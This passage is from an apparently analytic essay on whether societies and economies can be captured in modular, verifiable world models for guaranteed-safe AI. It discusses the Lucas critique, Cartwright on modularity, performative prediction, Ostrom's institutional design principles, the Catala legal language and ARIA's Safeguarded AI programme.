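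Another objection concerns the step from individuals to the economy. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, calls it mind-boggling that Lucas's followers consider their own models immune to the critique. These models often use a single representative agent to stand in for millions of people, assuming that their plans are all compatible. But an average can change even when none of the individuals does. Suppose one household spends 90 pence of every extra pound and another spends 50. If extra income is split equally, together they spend 70 pence in the pound. If a tax reform sends three quarters of it to the first household, they spend 80. A modeller who sees only the average would think that the public's taste for spending had changed.

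Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide tested this in a simulation published in 2013. They generated data from an artificial economy of many different households under several tax policies, then fitted a model with one representative agent. The preferences and technology in the artificial economy stayed the same throughout, but the model's estimates of both shifted with the tax policy. Its errors about the effects of policy were large compared with its estimated uncertainty. Nobody can know that preferences and technology are constant in a real economy, but the economists had fixed them in this one, so they knew the failure came from merging the households into a single agent.

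### The modularity dispute

Philosophers have a more general version of this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* summarises the old idea that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E. Ideally, one would find out what C does by changing it without disturbing anything else. A causal system that always permits this is called *modular*. A library of social models needs something similar, since its users expect to replace one part, such as the tax system, and keep the rest.

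Nancy Cartwright's *Modularity* (2001) argues against the view, held by several philosophers, that all causal systems are modular. Very roughly, she takes modularity to mean that each effect has a cause of its own, which affects nothing else except through that effect. Her counterexample is a toaster. When the toast is done, a heated sensor completes a circuit, and a magnet releases a lever. The lever's movement pushes up the rack and also breaks the circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so as long as the toaster works, nothing else moves the rack. The rack therefore has no cause of its own, even though the lever causes it to move. Cartwright adds that if all causal systems were modular, nobody could build a bomb that is impossible to defuse.

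Daniel Hausman argued that the causes we usually name are never the complete causes. In a toaster, the rack's movement depends on the bolts as well as the lever, but the circuit does not depend on the bolts, so each effect has a cause the other lacks. Cartwright answers that the bolts help make the object a toaster of this design and are not among the causes at work inside it. Loosening them would break the connection between lever and rack, whereas an experimenter needs to shift the rack by a chosen amount without changing that connection.

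Hausman and Woodward (1999) defended a closely related principle in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*. The causal Markov condition says that once we know a variable's direct causes, learning its value gives us no further information about anything except its effects. For instance, once we know the air pressure, a barometer reading gives us no further information about the coming storm. Hausman and Woodward argued that anyone who thinks causes can be used to manipulate their effects is already committed to this condition. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), they granted that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument, and they rebuilt it. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) found that their argument was invalid as stated and that its intended conclusion was weaker than the causal Markov condition. A different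 definition of modularity would repair the argument, but according to the comment, the repaired version probably offers little new insight.

Cartwright seems to be right that causation does not require modularity, since the toaster is a counterexample. The full title of her paper also says that modularity "generally does" fail, but she supports this with examples and doesn't count how often it happens. She also explains how people manage without modularity. For example, a medicine affects patients both through the drug and through the feeling that somebody is caring for them. Doctors separate the two effects by giving other patients a dummy pill and subtracting their improvement, rather than by looking for a way to give the drug with no psychological effect. If patients improve by 12 points on the medicine and by 5 on the dummy, the drug accounts for 7.

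Economists can seldom separate the mechanisms through which a policy acts. When a central bank cuts its interest rate, borrowing becomes cheaper, and the public also learns that the bank is worried about the economy. The bank cannot make a dummy cut that conveys the worry without changing the cost of borrowing. A modeller can always treat inseparable mechanisms as one part, but in an economy that part might end up including nearly everything.

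### Models that change what they describe

Expected inflation exists whether or not economists study it, but sometimes describing a thing changes it. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a *looping effect*. People, unlike quarks, may learn how experts have classified them and change their behaviour, and the experts then have to revise the classification. One of his main examples was multiple personality. In the early 1970s few psychiatrists diagnosed it, and a typical patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade diagnoses had multiplied, and the average number of personalities had reached 17. Some psychiatrists replied that they had only become better at recognising a real disorder. That might explain the rise in patients, but it less easily explains the rise in personalities per patient.

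Donald MacKenzie found a case in finance where traders' use of a model made it more accurate. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a theory of what an option, the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, ought to cost. At first, prices on the new options exchange in Chicago often differed from the formula's. Traders used sheets of prices calculated from the formula to look for underpriced or overpriced options, and their trades helped move market prices closer to it. MacKenzie called this *performativity*. He acknowledged that cheaper trading and easier borrowing had also made the theory's assumptions more realistic.

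After the stock-market crash of October 1987, option prices departed from the formula, and the discrepancy has persisted. MacKenzie thought that another use of the theory may have deepened the crash. Many funds had bought *portfolio insurance*, a strategy that required them to sell shares automatically as prices fell, and their sales pushed prices down further. An auditor who checked the formula against the market in 1986 would have found an excellent fit, partly because people were using the formula.

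In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this kind of feedback a mathematical form, *performative prediction*. A model with parameters $\theta$ gives rise to data with the distribution $D(\theta)$, because people react to the model's predictions. Its developers retrain it on the new data, people react to the new model, and so on. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it gives rise to leaves it unchanged. Suppose that the distance between two of the distributions is never more than $\varepsilon$ times the distance between the models behind them:

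$$W\bigl(D(\theta), D(\theta')\bigr) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert.$$

The distance $W$ measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose too that the error which training minimises curves upward around its minimum at a rate of at least $\gamma$, and that its slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of change in the model or the data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

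$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

They also showed that without these conditions it may never settle.

Suppose a clinic forecasts its number of patients each day, using yesterday's number as the new forecast. A high forecast $f$ keeps some people away, so $150 - 0.5f$ come. With half the squared difference between forecast and outcome as the error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. Starting from a forecast of 110, the numbers are 95, 102.5, 98.75 and so on, settling at 100. If people react three times as strongly and the number is $250 - 1.5f$, a forecast of 100 is still exactly right, but starting from 110 the numbers are 85, 122.5 and 66.25, and they swing more widely every day. The small-gain condition applies here too, with the public as one of the two machines.

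Components that each meet the condition may not settle when they are composed. Suppose two apps each publish a forecast, and the number of patients is $250 - 0.75f_1 - 0.75f_2$. Each app's forecast would settle if the other's stayed fixed, because its own $\varepsilon$ is 0.75. If both apps update every day, the numbers are the same as before, 85, 122.5 and 66.25, and the forecasts do not settle. If the apps update on alternate days, the forecasts do settle. Whether they settle therefore depends on timing that neither developer controls.

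The original theorem applies only when the error function has a single smooth valley in the space of parameters, which rules out neural networks. In 2023 Mehrnaz Mofakhami, Ioannis Mitliagkas and Gauthier Gidel dropped this requirement by making the more natural assumption that people respond to a model's predictions rather than its parameters. Georgios Piliouras and Fang-Yi Yu proved in 2022 that several forecasters of the same outcome can settle if they update cautiously but can behave chaotically if they do not. John Miller, Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic showed in 2021 that a stable model can be much worse than the best available one, and gave conditions under which developers can look for the best one directly.

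Even a stable and accurate forecast can do harm. If a bank predicts that a borrower will probably default, it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely, which may make the prediction come true. Checking the model's accuracy would not reveal this problem, so a safety specification has to refer to what happens to the borrower.

### Social parts that last

Society may still have parts worth modelling, since some social arrangements have lasted longer than mechanical parts such as pumps. Simon included organisations among his nearly decomposable systems because two employees of the same department generally deal with each other more than with people in other departments. In 1991 he added that a visitor from Mars who could see social structure through a telescope would find much of a modern economy inside organisations, with markets as the lines between them.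 This supports modelling firms and departments separately for everyday purposes. But the amount of contact is a poor guide to influence in an organisation, since a head office may write to a branch only once a year and use that letter to close it.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics for her studies of shared resources, used a different kind of part as her basic unit, the *action situation*. An analyst describes it by listing the participants, the positions they hold, the actions open to them, the possible outcomes, how much control each participant has, what they know, and the costs and benefits. Each of these seven elements has its own type of rule that shapes it. This scheme is close to a typed interface, and game theorists will recognise most of the elements.

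One of Ostrom's cases is the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common pasture than he could feed over the winter. Villagers could easily check this by counting the cows, and the rule was still in force centuries later. From many such cases she drew eight *design principles*, including clear boundaries, monitoring, and penalties that start small. In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found that the evidence largely supported the principles. So it is possible to generalise about which institutions last, but the principles are still far from a law of behaviour that a verifier could use.

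Ostrom's work on irrigation in Nepal shows how a social part can depend on a physical one. Farmers at the head of a canal can take water before it reaches those at the tail. But a dam made of stones and branches needs constant repair, and the farmers at the head need the labour of those at the tail, which gives them a reason to leave some water. In 1993 Ostrom and Roy Gardner reported that canals with permanent concrete headworks tended to share water less equally. An engineer's model would predict that a concrete dam delivers more water, and a sociologist's model, written before that dam was built, would predict that the farmers share it. Joined together, the two models would wrongly predict that the farmers share the water as before, unless the interface included the need for labour, which neither specialist had much reason to mention.

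In 2011 Michael McGinnis extended Ostrom's framework to networks. Two action situations are *adjacent* if the outcome of one helps to determine an element of the other. For example, a village meeting that sets the penalties for taking water out of turn is adjacent to the daily taking of water. McGinnis's illustrations included the Maine lobster fishery. Linking situations this way is effectively composition, and it matches how institutions work, since people in one setting make the rules for another. But McGinnis's links record which situation affects which without a function that specifies how, so an analyst can use them to decide where to look for consequences but not to calculate them.

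Law comes closer to being a component that a computer can run. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented Catala, a programming language for legislation, in 2021. Statutes typically state a general rule in one place and exceptions in others, and Catala follows this structure so that lawyers can compare the program with the text paragraph by paragraph. Under section 121 of the American tax code, for instance, people who sell their home pay no tax on the first $250,000 of profit, and some married couples pay none on the first $500,000. In Catala the second figure is an exception, which replaces the general rule when it applies. If two exceptions of equal rank apply and conflict, the program reports an error.

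Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant to verify the central steps of the translation into ordinary code. They also wrote the rules for French family benefits in Catala, which revealed a mistake in the government's own implementation. This is good evidence that some legal rules compose and that writing them formally is worth the effort. However, these rules amount to calculations, and Catala is less useful for laws that depend on whether somebody acted reasonably.

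A statute encoded as a program also gives a world model only the rules, not how people respond to them. Section 121 requires sellers to have owned and lived in the home for at least two of the last five years. The program will calculate the tax correctly for any seller until Congress changes the law, but it does not predict that someone who has lived in a house for 23 months will wait another month to sell. If Congress raised the requirement to three years, a modeller could replace one line of the program but would have to estimate again when people sell their homes.

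### What guaranteed-safe AI can ask of social models

In the draft *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues against leaving society out of the world model, because an AI system's unforeseen consequences affect the social world as much as the physical one. He uses the steam locomotive to illustrate the value of a simple theory. It almost never leaves its rails, so its safety case can ignore streets, fields and beaches. Laws and customs constrain people to some extent, as rails constrain a locomotive, but people can recognize these constraints and may decide not to follow them.

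Dalrymple and colleagues themselves suspect that nobody can write an accurate enough model of human users or the world economy by hand. They also doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and open to inspection, and point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. One of their alternatives is to have AI systems learn the model or write it as a program. But they warn that learned models tend to be confidently wrong in new situations, and that using powerful AI will probably create new situations. Lucas's argument strengthens this concern, because deploying a capable AI system across an economy is a large-scale policy change, and all the available training data come from before it.

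Their other suggestion is to allow each person a whole set of possible behaviours, as the worst-case models of drivers and attackers do. In the inflation example, a cautious modeller might allow people to expect any inflation rate from 0 to 10 per cent. With actual inflation at 4 per cent, unemployment could then be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. This range is sound as long as the original equation holds, but it is too wide to be of much use to most finance ministers. If surveys justified limiting expectations to between 2 and 4 per cent, the range for unemployment would shrink to between 4 and 5 per cent. This is a sensible way to use social science in a safety proof, since it requires only limits on behaviour, not predictions. However, the difficulty of invariance returns, because the limits must also hold under the new policy.

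ARIA has funded some work on these problems. It reports that its Safeguarded AI programme supports six sociotechnical teams. One of them, led by Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute, is working on "field building for better formal models of society", which suggests that the field does not yet exist. In a 2025 paper, Edelman, Lowe and others criticised utility functions and lists of preferences as descriptions of what people want, and called for "thick" models that separate lasting values from passing preferences. If lasting values could be measured, they might be more autonomous in Haavelmo's sense than the preferences economists use now, but the paper is a proposal and does not test this. The other five projects mostly concern law, governance and how to decide what counts as acceptable risk, so they bear more on the safety specification than on the world model.

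In its revised thesis, ARIA lists macroeconomics beside climate, epidemiology and ecology as a field where it would like scientific models to become more formal and easier to audit. It does not aim at certified autonomous control in these fields. It says the target of verification there may have to shift "from correctness to consistency", because the evidence is mixed and the causal structure uncertain. This is a large concession, because a proof of safety requires a correct model or an over-approximation, and models that are consistent with one another can all be wrong.

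Consistency checks would still catch some serious mistakes. Suppose one team's model of the central bank holds inflation at 4 per cent for ever, while another team's model of households has them expecting 2 per cent for ever. If expected inflation is a declared variable, software could report that the households never learn, and somebody would correct the model before a government relied on it. If the second team had supplied the equation $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$ instead, the two models would not contradict each other, and the team could cite twenty years of data that fit its equation.
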